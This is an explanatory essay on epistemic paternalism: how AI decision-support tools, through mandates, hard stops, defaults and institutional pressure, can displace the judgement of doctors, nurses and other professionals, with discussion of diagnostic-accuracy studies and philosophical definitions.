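# Epistemic paternalism and the displacement of professional judgement by AI decision support

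## How a decision-support system enters a professional's decision

A decision-support system is software that gives a professional a prediction, warning or recommendation about a particular case. Hospitals have used such systems since the 1980s. Judges in some courts see a computed estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and caseworkers in some child-protection agencies see a risk score beside a new report of neglect. People usually assume that the professional weighs this output with everything else they know before deciding.

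That assumption is harder to maintain now that some systems beat doctors on tests of diagnosis. A hospital that trusts its software more than its staff has a reason to limit how far the staff can depart from it. Doing so may amount to epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, in order to improve what they believe or understand. Displacement is any process, planned or unplanned, by which a professional's own judgement stops determining the decision.

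*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, an article on the ethics of medical AI, describes a broader definition of decision support as widely shared in medicine. This definition covers any knowledge or patient-specific information that reaches clinicians, staff or patients, filtered and timed to improve care, so a reminder would count. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about displacement, because a prediction about one patient can contradict the doctor in a way that a reminder usually can't.

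### Four kinds of system

The simplest systems apply fixed rules, such as showing a warning when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. Even rules this simple can depend on a doctor's judgement. One example is the rule for identifying sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The current definition for children requires a suspected infection and a score of at least two on a scale of organ failure. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, point out that "suspected infection" in practice means that a doctor ordered a microbiological test. Software that applies the definition therefore depends on a doctor having already suspected an infection.

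Developers build a statistical risk score by fitting a model to past cases, and the model then estimates how likely some event is in a new one. Emergency triage, where a nurse decides who needs care first, is a natural use. Taylor and colleagues studied an AI-informed triage tool in an emergency department. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) reports that nurses who had the tool identified patients in need of critical care more accurately, and that patients moved through the department faster.

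An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, for instance "diabetic retinopathy" (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) to a photograph of the back of the eye. Software caught up with doctors early at this kind of task. Liu and colleagues reviewed 82 comparisons in 2019 and found that deep-learning models read medical images about as well as health professionals did. This finding is a poor guide to the rest of medicine. Sokol and colleagues note that reading an image is a self-contained task in which the software can often ignore the wider context, and that doctors in visual specialities already have low error rates of one to two per cent, compared with around fifteen per cent in many other areas.

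Language models, the newest kind of decision-support system, take in and produce text. A doctor can paste in a patient's history and get back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons for each. The doctor can also ask follow-up questions or object, which isn't possible with a risk score.

### From patient data to action

*Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, from TORCH, a humanities research centre at Oxford, describes a hypothetical 68-year-old who arrives at a hospital with symptoms that fit either a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach or bowel problem. The doctor suspects the less urgent problem and recommends outpatient follow-up. But the hospital's diagnostic system gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends admitting the patient at once and running more cardiac tests.

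The doctor and the software start with different data. If the doctor has noticed that the pain follows meals but hasn't typed this into the record, the system's estimate leaves it out. Systems can also lose information that is in the record. Sokol and colleagues describe two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements match at one moment. A model that uses only the measurements from that moment will give both the same prediction, though one is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. Some developers make the opposite error and let a model use a test result from the time staff took the sample, hours before the laboratory reported it. Such a model does well in development but can't work at the bedside.

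A system's output may be a prediction, such as "high probability of a cardiac event", or a recommendation, such as "admit at once". Turning the prediction into the recommendation requires someone to decide how much risk justifies a hospital bed, and the doctor often sees only the result. This is why Sokol and colleagues call "decision support" a misnomer for most current tools, which present ready-made conclusions that compete with the doctor's own judgement and do little to help the doctor reach one. Designers also choose when the system shows any output. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) discusses a proposal to show a diagnosis only when the system's confidence is well above the individual physician's own success rate for that disease. A doctor who saw a diagnosis would then know that the software had the better record.

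How a tool displays its advice can affect whether professionals keep using it. The cardiac warning could interrupt the doctor with a pop-up, sit in a side panel, or wait behind a button. Doctors can easily stop using a tool that waits behind a button. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective trial, which followed emergency doctors as they worked and found that they stopped opening an accurate tool as their shifts wore on.

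The doctor then accepts the output, rejects it, ignores it or looks for more evidence. This choice is difficult because the doctor can't yet tell why the output conflicts with their own judgement. Kempt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict, using breast-cancer detection as an example. In the first, the doctor has copied down the wrong treatment history. In the second, the software malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints. In the third, the software reports early cancer, the doctor finds none, and both conclusions are reasonable readings of the evidence. Only the third is a real disagreement. Kempt and colleagues thought that doctors could not settle it by exchanging reasons, as they would with a colleague, because the systems of the time offered none. Language models can give reasons, which weakens that point, although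 a fluent justification may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

In the last step, somebody admits the patient or sends them home. Over the course of these steps, the doctor's judgement can stop determining that outcome in several ways.

- The hospital may require the doctor to consult the output, or to follow it. This constrains the response before the patient has even arrived.
- The software may block the action. A hard stop is a block that prevents an action, or allows it only after a special step. Here it might refuse a discharge order until someone enters a cardiac test result.
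- A default may steer the doctor. If the order form opens with "admit" already ticked, the doctor can untick it, but has to do something to get the outcome they would otherwise have chosen.
- The output may persuade the doctor. Sometimes this is just learning from good evidence. In other cases it is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice, or to rely on its silence, when other available evidence shows it is wrong.
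- The arrangement may leave the doctor out, so that the software places the admission order and no professional decides this patient's case.

Doctors influenced by a default or a confident message may sincerely report that they made up their own minds, whereas they know when a hard stop has blocked them. Staff complaints are therefore a poor guide to how much a system displaces professional judgement.

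### Levels of human control

The same software can have very different amounts of authority. Kempt and colleagues sort diagnostic systems into three levels by how much control humans keep, using a scheme that Yu and colleagues introduced and Braun and colleagues worked out for the clinic.

A conventional system takes in patient data and returns a statement for the clinician to consider. Kempt and colleagues give modest examples, such as a chatbot that takes a patient's medical history. An integrative system gathers patient data on its own, presents its result to the clinician and writes it into the health record. It may do most of the cognitive work, but it doesn't make the decision. A fully autonomous system collects the evidence, produces the diagnosis and recommends the treatment, with few points where a human can step in.

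For the 68-year-old, a conventional system would return a probability after the doctor typed in the symptoms. An integrative system would pull the heart tracing and blood results itself, and the record would already contain the words "probable cardiac event" when the doctor opened it. The doctor would have the same formal authority in both cases, but with the integrative system would see the software's conclusion before forming what is meant to be an independent view.

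The scheme ranks systems by how much control they have over a decision, not by how well they perform. A crude rule that discharged patients automatically would be fully autonomous, while an excellent diagnostic model that doctors were free to ignore would be conventional. In 2022 Kempt and colleagues set full autonomy aside as too speculative to analyse. That was reasonable then, but software can now choose the questions, order the tests and reach the diagnosis, at least in simulation. Hospitals and their regulators increasingly choose how much autonomy a system has.

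"Fully autonomous" is also a slightly loose term for a system that only recommends treatment, because someone still has to act on the recommendation. A stricter usage reserves "autonomous system" for one whose output takes effect without a professional deciding the individual case. The opposite is a "human in the loop" arrangement, in which a person must first review or approve the output. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* takes its title from the vagueness of that phrase, since laws and guidelines call for a human without specifying what the human should do. On one reading in that article, control requires only the power to overrule the machine at the points that matter, not involvement in every step.

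### Override and overrule

A professional *overrules* a system by rejecting its output and acting on their own judgement, as when the doctor sends the 68-year-old home despite the cardiac warning. A system, or the institution behind it, *overrides* a professional by blocking or replacing the professional's decision, as when the software blocks the doctor's discharge order.

In hospital studies of prescribing software, an "alert override" is a doctor's dismissal of a warning, not the software overruling the doctor. A high override rate therefore means that doctors frequently overrule the software. Some hard stops fall between a warning the doctor can dismiss and an absolute block. If the order goes through after a phone call to a pharmacist, the doctor can still overrule the system, but doing so takes time and can be awkward.

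### How well current systems diagnose

As of late 2026, the best systems diagnose written cases much more accurately than individual generalist doctors. There is much less evidence about how accurately they diagnose live patients.

Medical exam questions are no longer an informative test of AI models. In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model from OpenEvidence, which supplies AI to clinicians, had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. Such questions were never much like practice, because they present the relevant facts in a paragraph. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, a doctor who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

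Microsoft's researchers built a harder test and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. The doctor or the AI starts with a little information from a written case, asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. The benchmark has 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency admissions. The researchers' system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of medical experts who consider possible diagnoses and decide what to find out next. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83.2 per cent of the journal cases and 80.3 per cent of the emergency ones, while generalist physicians were right in 36.1 and 46.8 per cent.

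Microsoft had announced an earlier version of this comparison in 2025, with 85.5 per cent for the system and 20 per cent for 21 experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues, which are a normal part of medical work. In the newer study, textbooks and online references raised the doctors' score on the journal cases from 22 to 36 per cent, still far below the system's, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The doctors still could not consult colleagues, and Microsoft did not test specialist teams. This makes the comparison less fair on highly unusual cases, which in practice would often go to specialists rather than a lone generalist. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the doctors scored more than thirty points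 below the system there too.

A more serious limitation is that the system was not tested with real patients. One AI program answered its questions from the original records, and another graded its diagnoses. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves, or describe a pain in a way that fits no diagnosis. The journal published these cases because they were unusual, so they also can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a passing virus. EconoTimes notes that the simulation did not establish anything about the quality of treatment or patient outcomes.

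In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues gave the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to two doctors and to a preview version of OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. They did this at three stages of care, beginning with triage, according to Smithsonian magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients*. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model had only the information available to the physicians at the time. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, said in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) that the team had not preprocessed the data at all. The model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians, according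 to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). With 76 patients, the difference is about nine people, so the exact margin is uncertain. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the result probably understates what current systems can do with the same records.

The model worked from charts written by clinicians who had already met the patients, decided what to ask and recorded what seemed important, so it had the benefit of their work. The researchers did not think their results showed that AI was ready to practise alone, and in the abstract, which MedicalBrief reprints, they call for prospective trials.

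Doctors also have to choose treatments, and The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) concluded in August that they were still better than AI at weighing the options. Rao and colleagues (2026), as summarised by M3 Global Research, found that language models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several remain possible. Doctors do this too. Sokol and colleagues list this premature closure as one of the two most common causes of poor diagnostic reasoning, and say it seems to be more frequent in experts. Rao and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't show that a doctor would do better on the same case.

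Nearly all of these comparisons test the software against doctors, whereas decision support gives doctors the software's output to consider. A high score for the system alone doesn't guarantee better decisions by the people who use it. The triage nurses in Taylor and colleagues' study did improve, but Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time without changing their accuracy. In Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel, patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly while physicians assess them independently. This will test the system on patients rather than written cases, but it won't show what doctors do with its advice.

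## What counts as epistemic paternalism toward a professional

A hospital might show its software's output in a side panel, or it might block every order that conflicts with it. Whether such a measure is epistemic paternalism affects how the hospital must defend it. If the hospital only wants to protect patients, it needs evidence that patients do better. If it also wants to correct how its doctors think, it owes the doctors a justification too, because competent adults normally get to decide how to find things out.

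Paternalism means limiting people's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Seat-belt laws are a standard example. Epistemic paternalism is the kind that aims to improve people's beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman named it in a 1991 paper, and his best-known example is American judges keeping some evidence from juries.

### Keeping evidence from a jury

Suppose a defendant on trial for burglary has two earlier burglary convictions. The convictions are relevant, since they make it somewhat more likely that the defendant is guilty. A judge may still keep them from the jury, because the people who wrote the US rules of evidence thought some kinds of evidence would mislead jurors. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes Goldman's explanation that the rules protect jurors from their own "folly", much as parents keep dangerous toys away from children.

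The judge breaks a norm that Joshi (2025) sets out in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*. From a purely epistemic point of view, someone who controls the evidence on a question should pass on everything relevant that takes almost no effort to provide. More evidence would bring jurors closer to the truth if they gave every fact its proper weight. Since they don't, a smaller set of facts may lead them to a more accurate verdict.

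Goldman judged such interference only by whether people end up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones, a standard philosophers call veritism. Croce summarises the account in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* as a more reliable party protecting a less reliable one from error in a way that stops the less reliable party from using their own judgement as they think best.

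Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defended the practice in a 2013 book, turned this into three conditions. Critics of epistemic paternalism have largely adopted them too. An act has to meet all three:

- Interference: it restricts someone's freedom to conduct an inquiry in whatever way they see fit.
- Non-consultation: whoever interferes doesn't ask that person whether the interference should happen.
- Improvement: its purpose is to make that person epistemically better off.

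Interference can be epistemically paternalistic even if the person would have welcomed it, so long as nobody asked them. It doesn't have to work either, because the improvement condition is about purpose. Croce imagines an absent-minded professor who tells a student to work through a solved problem as if it were still open. A week later, the professor forgets this advice and gives away the answer, meaning to help. This is epistemic paternalism, though clumsy. A health department that imposed a diagnostic model in the hope of making doctors more accurate would also be acting paternalistically, even if the model turned out to be worse than the doctors.

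### The compulsory prediction model

That health department is a stock example in this literature. It makes clinicians use prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis so that they don't overestimate their own abilities. Croce introduces the subject with this example and the jury example.

The judge restricts what jurors can find out, while the health department, on Croce's analysis, restricts how clinicians collect information. Clinicians have to gather the facts the model uses, which may not be the ones they would have looked for, and base the diagnosis on its result. Suppose that, for the 68-year-old from the previous section, the model has no field for pain after meals. The doctor can still ask about meals, but if the diagnosis has to rest on the model's result, the answer can't change it.

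A hospital could impose either constraint without the other. For example, it could require doctors to calculate a score but leave them free to reject it. A stricter rule would require them to base the diagnosis on the score. Croce assumes, as many philosophers do, that people can't believe things on command. Under the stricter rule, a department can therefore make a doctor write "probable cardiac event" in the record, but it can't make the doctor believe it. A doctor who privately disagrees loses control of the decision without gaining better beliefs.

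The example is also simpler than real cases, because the department says it aims to correct overconfidence, whereas most actual health departments would talk about missed heart attacks.

### Jackson's four definitions

A definition that fits the jury may not fit the clinicians. Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* starts with a definition close to Goldman's and revises it three times, each time because it misclassifies a case.

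On the initial definition, epistemic paternalism is withholding evidence from someone, without their consent, to make it more likely that they believe truths or avoid errors. This assumes veritism, the controversial view that true belief is the basic epistemic good. A teacher might interfere to give students better reasons for something they already believe, and that seems to be epistemic paternalism too. Jackson therefore changes the goal to the person's "own epistemic good", which can include knowledge and justified belief. Pritchard would also count understanding, and Croce adds good intellectual character. On the veritist standard, a system that made a doctor right more often but left the doctor unable to say why would do well, but it would do badly if the goal were understanding.

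The revised definition still covers only withholding information, but people can interfere with an inquiry in many other ways. They can give away the ending of a film, or tell a patient about a medical condition the patient has asked not to hear about, a case Bullock also discusses in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*. A teacher can influence how students weigh the facts without changing the facts themselves, for instance by praising one theory's simplicity and never mentioning that a good theory should also explain a lot. The order of the evidence can also change a conclusion. Bullock adds deception, such as teaching Newton's mechanics as the complete truth to prepare students for quantum mechanics, and coercion by threats. Decision-support systems mostly supply information, so a definition limited to withholding would miss most of what they do.

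Jackson's third version is therefore *interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good*. It differs from Ahlstrom-Vij's mainly in requiring a lack of consent rather than a lack of consultation. Jackson prefers consent because someone can consult you, hear you say no and go ahead anyway. A hospital can do this by putting new software before a staff committee and then buying it against the committee's advice. Croce reads Ahlstrom-Vij's condition loosely enough to cover such cases, taking it to apply also to someone who knows what the other person wants and disregards it. On that reading the two definitions differ less, but "consent" is the clearer word.

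Writing a book can meet this version's conditions without being paternalistic. If a professor assigns your book on the philosophy of mind and some students radically change their views, you have influenced their inquiry and left them better informed, though they never consented to your writing it.

Jackson doesn't think any single repair deals with this case. The interference should be intentional, because otherwise people would constantly be acting paternalistically by not sharing everything they know. But you did intend to improve your readers' understanding. Having no particular reader in mind doesn't rule out paternalism, since a government that walls off a dangerous stretch of mountain path acts paternalistically toward whoever comes along. Perhaps the students did consent, by enrolling in the course. Someone who picks the book up in a library has agreed to read it, which seems to matter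 more than whether they agreed to its being written. Finally, the interference may have to be large enough, since nobody would call it paternalism when a talkative neighbour tells you things you didn't want to know.

Jackson ends by defining epistemic paternalism as *intentionally and significantly interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good*. Jackson considers something close to this definition promising, but admits that "significantly" and "consent" need more work. The phrase "for their own epistemic good" is at least as problematic when the definition is applied to professionals.

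### Whose good, and which good?

Bullock divides epistemic paternalism in three ways. It is direct when the person whose inquiry suffers interference is also the one who benefits, as with a patient who receives unwanted medical news. It is indirect when someone else benefits. A tutor might trick one student into expecting a surprise exam, for example, so that the student's classmates learn from better-informed discussions. Paternalism is unmixed when the only motive is epistemic improvement, and mixed when there are other motives too. It is soft when the interferer judges the person incapable of making decisions about their own inquiry, as with a child, and hard when the person is competent. (This has nothing to do with hard stops.)

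Epistemic paternalism toward a qualified doctor is normally hard paternalism, meaning that it interferes with the inquiry of someone competent to run it. The health department in Croce's example thinks that clinicians overrate themselves, not that they can't run an inquiry.

It is less obvious whether making doctors use a model is direct or indirect epistemic paternalism. The doctor gets a more accurate belief about the patient's heart, and the patient may live as a result. This isn't quite like Bullock's indirect case either, because the student's classmates gain knowledge, whereas the patient mainly gains health. Pritchard notes, as Goldman did, that the rules of evidence in the jury example mainly benefit defendants rather than jurors, but still accepts the example as genuine epistemic paternalism because the court controls what jurors learn, without their consent, to promote epistemic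 goods. If that reasoning is right, making doctors use a model can also be epistemic paternalism, even though patients are the main beneficiaries.

The motive is a harder problem. Jackson asks what a judge would do if false beliefs in the jury somehow led to the right people going to prison. The judge would probably stop trying to make the jury's beliefs accurate, which suggests that accuracy was never the main concern. A hospital would fail the same test, because it would switch the model off if doctors with less accurate beliefs somehow had healthier patients.

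Jackson sees a dilemma in defining epistemic paternalism by its motive. If the motive must be purely epistemic, such paternalism hardly ever happens outside classes on abstract subjects. If mixed motives are allowed, it is unclear what is distinctively epistemic about it. In discussing whether such interference is justified, Jackson works on the assumption that an act with mainly non-epistemic motives doesn't count, which would leave very little in medicine that does. Bullock's wording is broader, requiring only that the interference aim at epistemic improvement "exclusively or not", and Bullock treats the jury as a good example of mixed motives.

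The most useful account for professionals is Patrick Bondy's, in the collection that *Epistemic Paternalism* (Bernal and Axtell, 2020) introduces. Bondy counts an interference as epistemic if it aims at epistemic goods, even if those goods are wanted for what they lead to, including benefits for people whom the subject will affect. For example, a hospital wants a doctor to estimate cardiac risk accurately because accurate estimates lead to the right admissions. If the hospital interferes to make those estimates more accurate, the interference is still epistemic.

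This seems the best place to draw the line because it separates measures that work by improving the doctor's beliefs from measures that work regardless of what the doctor believes. It doesn't settle whether epistemic paternalism needs its own justification, which Bullock doubts.

### Does taking the job count as consent?

Bernal and Axtell say that people who take on certain roles consent to having information withheld from them. Their examples are a scientist who follows the protocol of a blinded experiment and a citizen who agrees to serve on a jury. By the same reasoning, a doctor might consent to decision-support software by taking a job at a hospital that uses it.

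The scientist is a better example of consent than the juror. Scientists know about the blinding, understand its purpose and can decline to join the experiment. Jurors serve because a court summons them, so their consent is doubtful. Many doctors are somewhere in between. A doctor who joined a hospital in 2015 didn't agree to an AI model that arrived in 2026, and may be unable to refuse it without resigning.

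Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, makes a similar point about people who install health apps. They consent to using the app, but not necessarily to each later influence on their choices, especially if they don't know about it. For example, an app might silently leave certain foods out of its suggestions. Kühler compares this to a friend who has your permission to give you advice but hides good options from you because they think the options are bad for you.

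The hospital equivalent is the confidence threshold that Kempt and colleagues discuss, below which the software shows no diagnosis. Doctors can agree to the threshold if they know about it, but a doctor who assumes that an empty panel means the software found nothing has not agreed to have low-confidence diagnoses withheld.

Genuine consent is still possible. Croce mentions Joel Feinberg's view that a coercive rule isn't paternalistic if the people it binds have approved it. If the doctors in a cardiology department vote to make a risk score compulsory for themselves, those who voted for it can hardly complain of paternalism, but those who voted against it can, at least if the rule is meant to improve their reasoning.

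### Who is the paternalist?

If paternalism has to be intentional, it is unclear how software could be paternalistic. Kühler loosens Gerald Dworkin's well-known definition of paternalism to argue that it can be. Kühler accepts that a health app has no intentions and no concept of what is good for its user, but argues that it pursues a goal and has a programmed measure of health that serves in place of such a concept. In Kühler's view, if such an app also chooses its own ways of influencing users, the app itself is the paternalist.

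A reviewer suggested to Kühler that the paternalist could be an insurer that makes patients use the app, rather than the app itself. Kühler replied that parents may tell an older child to watch over a younger one, and that the older child then acts paternalistically even if the parents do too. This analogy doesn't help much, because the older child has intentions and the dispute was about whether software can be paternalistic without them. The parents also remain responsible for what they asked the child to do.

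With professionals, someone is nearly always in the position of the parents. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, observes that algorithmic paternalism seems to have no "pater", nobody to ask or hold accountable. It may feel that way to a doctor who sees a warning, but somebody chose to install the system, set the level of risk that triggers the warning, and decided whether doctors could dismiss it. Croce argues that groups and institutions can be paternalists as well as individuals, so one person need not have made all these decisions.

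It helps to know who imposed a restriction and why, because the same restriction can serve different motives. A regulator may want fewer missed heart attacks, while the vendor wants hospitals to renew their licences. If a hospital turns on a warning because it thinks its doctors miss things, the hospital is being paternalistic, but a vendor that designed the warning to make its product look impressive is not, even though the doctor sees the same message.

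Kühler's position is more persuasive for systems that choose their own methods. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to reduce missed diagnoses, and the agent learns that one doctor responds to interruptions and another to a reworded summary. Nobody at the hospital chose the rewording, and perhaps nobody knows about it. But the hospital chose the goal and let the agent decide how to pursue it. Similarly, the government walled off the mountain path without knowing which hikers it would turn back.

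### Five arrangements and a verdict on each

The conditions classify arrangements quite differently even when a doctor might find them equally annoying. Suppose again that the doctor wants to send the 68-year-old home and the software reports a high probability of a cardiac event.

An *optional suggestion* isn't epistemic paternalism. If the probability appears in a panel that the doctor may ignore, the doctor has one more piece of evidence and can still inquire in any way they like. This is closer to informing the doctor than to manipulating them. The exception is a panel that leaves things out without telling the doctor. Suppose the hospital has removed rare diagnoses from the panel because it thinks they distract doctors. The doctor may still ignore the panel, but doesn't know that anything is missing from it. The hospital is then withholding evidence as Goldman's judge does, but without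 published rules of evidence.

A compulsory risk score is the clearest case of epistemic paternalism, provided that the hospital introduced it to correct doctors' estimates and didn't get their consent. The doctor has to enter certain data and look at a number before deciding. This interferes with the doctor's inquiry even if the doctor may then reject the number, although glancing at a score that the software has already calculated may be too small an interference to count. If the doctor must also base the diagnosis on the score, as in Croce's example, the interference is clearly significant. A score that doctors must fill in so that the hospital can bill correctly isn't epistemic paternalism, because its purpose isn't to correct their estimates.

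The same analysis applies outside medicine. If a law required judges to read a computed estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending before sentencing, in order to correct their own estimates, they would be in roughly the position of Goldman's juror.

Whether a *hard stop* is epistemic paternalism depends on what the doctor has to do to lift it. If the software won't accept a discharge order until the result of a cardiac test is in the record, the doctor has to gather evidence they had decided not to gather. This is epistemic paternalism because the hospital wants the doctor to learn something before acting. An absolute block on a dangerous dose is different because it works just as well if the doctor still believes the dose is safe. It restricts what the doctor does, for the patient's sake.

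Hofmann lists an AI-driven block on opioid prescribing under "impure" paternalism, which means restricting a wider group to protect some of its members. The label rightly focuses on the patients. Prescribers may have other objections to the block, but it isn't an attempt to improve their thinking.

A *preset order*, such as the ticked "admit" box, is usually a nudge, not epistemic paternalism. A nudge makes people more likely to pick the better option without ruling out the others. The ticked box mainly affects what the doctor does, and it may work best on a tired doctor who forms no belief about it. It becomes epistemic if the hospital expects doctors to read the tick as evidence that admission is appropriate and hopes to change their minds that way.

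Jackson does think that epistemic nudges exist and may be among the few easily justified forms of epistemic paternalism. Information has to come in some order, so one might as well choose the order that helps people understand it. This defence works for the order in which a screen lists test results. It works less well for the ticked box, because the hospital could have left both boxes empty.

An insurer's refusal to pay for care isn't paternalism of any kind when the aim is to save money. For example, the insurer's software predicts that a patient could manage without a hospital bed, and the insurer declines to pay for one. The refusal may well determine what happens, whatever the doctor thinks. But the insurer isn't trying to improve the doctor's beliefs or the patient's health, so the improvement condition isn't met.

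Insurers may say that they are steering doctors toward care with better evidence behind it. We can test this by adapting Jackson's question about the judge and asking whether the insurer would still intervene if the better-supported treatment cost more. An insurer that only ever steers doctors toward cheaper treatments is probably trying to save money. An insurer's refusal can still displace the doctor's judgement more completely than a risk score does, so an arrangement can be harmful even if it isn't paternalistic.

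### Paternalism toward patients

Most writing about "AI paternalism" in medicine concerns patients. Milian and Bhattacharyya (2023) used the phrase as the title of an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, and Kühler had already applied it to the users of health apps. The worry is that software will limit or steer patients' choices for their supposed good. McDougall, whom Hofmann quotes, saw a risk of returning "to more paternalistic medicine in a different guise".

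The usual example is a ranking of treatments. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, ranked them by how much they lengthened life and ignored quality of life. Some patients would give up a few months of life to avoid harsh chemotherapy. The list is in the wrong order for them, and nothing on it shows that somebody had to choose the order. Philosophers distinguish weak paternalism, which interferes with how people pursue their goals, from strong paternalism, which interferes with the goals themselves. Kühler thought that neither label fits health apps, because an app can't determine whether its user values health for its own sake or as a means to something else. Hofmann disagrees about AI in general, because systems can now predict people's preferences and override them. A ranking that puts survival ahead of what the patient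 wants comes close to strong paternalism.

Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, defends ranked lists because patients who get the treatments in scrambled order will exhaust themselves asking the doctor to compare them, while a ranked list leaves them enough energy to think about what they want. Gerdes's example is XDECIDE, a system for cancer treatment in which human experts discuss the AI's ranking before the patient and the oncologist see the report, and each of them can then suggest a preferred treatment. This is a good answer to people who object to any ranking, but it doesn't address the complaint that Watson's ranking used the wrong measure for some patients.

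Paternalism toward doctors is distinct from paternalism toward patients because it interferes with the doctor's inquiry, not the patient's. But the first can lead to the second. Suppose a hospital makes its oncologists follow an AI system's ranking of treatments because it thinks they misjudge which treatments work. Previously, an oncologist who heard that a patient wanted to be at home for a daughter's wedding could move a gentler treatment to the top. Now the oncologist can't, or has to justify the change to a committee. In trying to correct oncologists' beliefs about effectiveness, the hospital has also restricted their ability to adjust the plan to what the patient cares about.

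Less direct pressure can have the same effect, even when nobody intends paternalism toward clinicians or patients. Hofmann describes hospital scheduling algorithms that maximise the number of patients seen, which leads clinicians to spend less time on counselling and gives patients less chance to take part in the decision.

Gerdes describes another route, which she takes from Lorenzini and colleagues and calls "double paternalism". The doctor follows a recommendation from an accurate system without understanding it, and the patient then follows the doctor. *The Crumbling Pillar* similarly describes a double transfer of trust, in which doctor and patient both come to depend on the algorithm. The name "double paternalism" is slightly misleading, because a doctor who freely defers to the system because of its better record hasn't suffered paternalism. The patient still has the same problem,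 since neither doctor nor patient can explain why the system put this treatment first.

How far paternalism toward a doctor extends to the patient depends on what the doctor has to follow. If the doctor must use an estimate of cardiac risk, the patient can still hear the number and choose to go home. A compulsory treatment ranking is more worrying because it already includes a judgement about what the patient should want.

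## Mandates, blocks, defaults and outside pressure to follow the system

A hospital that wants its doctors to follow its software can require them to act on a score, block orders that conflict with it, pre-fill the order form, or interrupt them with a warning. These run roughly from the strongest constraint to the weakest, but a lot depends on how hard each one is to get past. A block that a doctor can lift with a quick phone call may constrain less than a warning if a manager counts how often doctors dismiss it. Insurers, courts and employers add pressure too, often without changing anything on the doctor's screen.

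### Compulsory scores

At the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners can't overrule a high risk score on their own. When someone reports possible neglect, software searches the county's records on the family and produces a score from 1 to 20, which estimates how likely it is that the child will later be removed from home. The screener normally decides whether to open an investigation, but above a certain score, county policy requires one unless the screener convinces a supervisor to waive it.

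Hospitals have similar rules for sepsis. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* described an alert that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received about a patient with leukaemia. Beebe thought the alert was mistaken, because leukaemia can raise the white-cell count much as an infection does. She still drew blood for a test, as the hospital's protocol called for. A nurse could skip the test with a doctor's approval, but risked discipline if skipping it turned out to be a mistake.

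The protocol failed in the usual way for a compulsory score. The professional knew something that the model left out or got wrong, and the rule discouraged them from acting on it. Obeying a false alarm also burdens the patient more than the nurse, who loses a few minutes while the patient is stuck with a needle and billed.

Compulsory scores can fail in the opposite direction when staff enter the data themselves. A professional who has already decided what the answer should be may enter data that produces it. The records will then show that the professional followed the system, even though they chose the result.

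### Hard stops

A hard stop is usually based on a rule about things that shouldn't occur together, such as a new prescription and a drug the patient already takes. When an order matches the rule, the system blocks it and shows the prescriber a warning window. Overriding the block is deliberately inconvenient and usually requires calling the pharmacy.

The best-known test of a hard stop is a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007 and published in 2010. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned prescribers who ordered the two together, but some prescribers went ahead anyway. Strom's team built what they called a "nearly hard stop", and Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how it worked in *Evaluating Health Information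 Technology’s Clinical Effects*.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to either the new alert or the existing phone calls. In the alert group, a clinician who ordered one drug for a patient already on the other saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The clinician could stop one of the drugs or phone the pharmacy and make the case for both. The only way to order both drugs without calling was to enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection, and clinicians did this only seven times.

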